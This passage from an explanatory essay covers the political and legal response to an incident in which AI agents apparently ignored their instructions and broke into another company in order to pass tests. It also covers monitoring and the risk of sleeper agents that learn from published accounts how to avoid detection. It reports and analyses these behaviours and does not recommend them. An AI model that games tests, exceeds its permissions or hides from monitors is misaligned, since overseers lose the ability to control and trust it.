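Some people took the warning shot as a reason to restrict powerful AI, while others took it as a reason to share it more widely. Hugging Face couldn't use the leading American models to investigate the attack because their safeguards blocked its requests, so it used a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. According to Platformer, frustration over this led Nvidia to launch an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open AI tools for defence. Many people worried about takeover would dislike this response because, although open models help defenders, developers can't withdraw them if they turn out to be dangerous.

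### What followed in law

Politicians reacted quickly. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* reports that on 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked Altman for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena later that month. By November, according to Nguyen and colleagues, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and attorneys general in several other states had also opened inquiries into the incident.

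There were also new bills, though their connection to the attack is less certain. One would require AI developers to publish arguments that their systems are safe, report critical incidents and undergo audits. Another, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to be able to turn their AI off quickly, even after losing control of it. Alexander welcomed both but cautioned in *The Hugging Face Incident* that it might be too soon to attribute them to the attack.

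So far the official response to the incident has mainly been investigations into one American company. This is more than the "approximately nothing" that Soares reported after COVID, and far less than the international treaty in titotal's story. The incident didn't properly test either prediction, because nobody died and no AI tried to seize power. An attack that killed people might provoke the reaction titotal expects. But the months before the incident are discouraging, because OpenAI's own staff saw warnings and let the tests go on. The company responded most strongly only after a break-in at another company.

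The response could also change which AIs people catch. Better monitoring should stop many agents that openly ignore their instructions in order to pass a test. Alexander warned in his pessimistic case of 2023 that fixing the failures people notice removes the faults that make an AI too stupid to hide, but leaves those that make it a successful sleeper agent. Future models can also read OpenAI's account of what gave the agents away, so an AI waiting for a better chance could learn from their failure without taking the risk itself.
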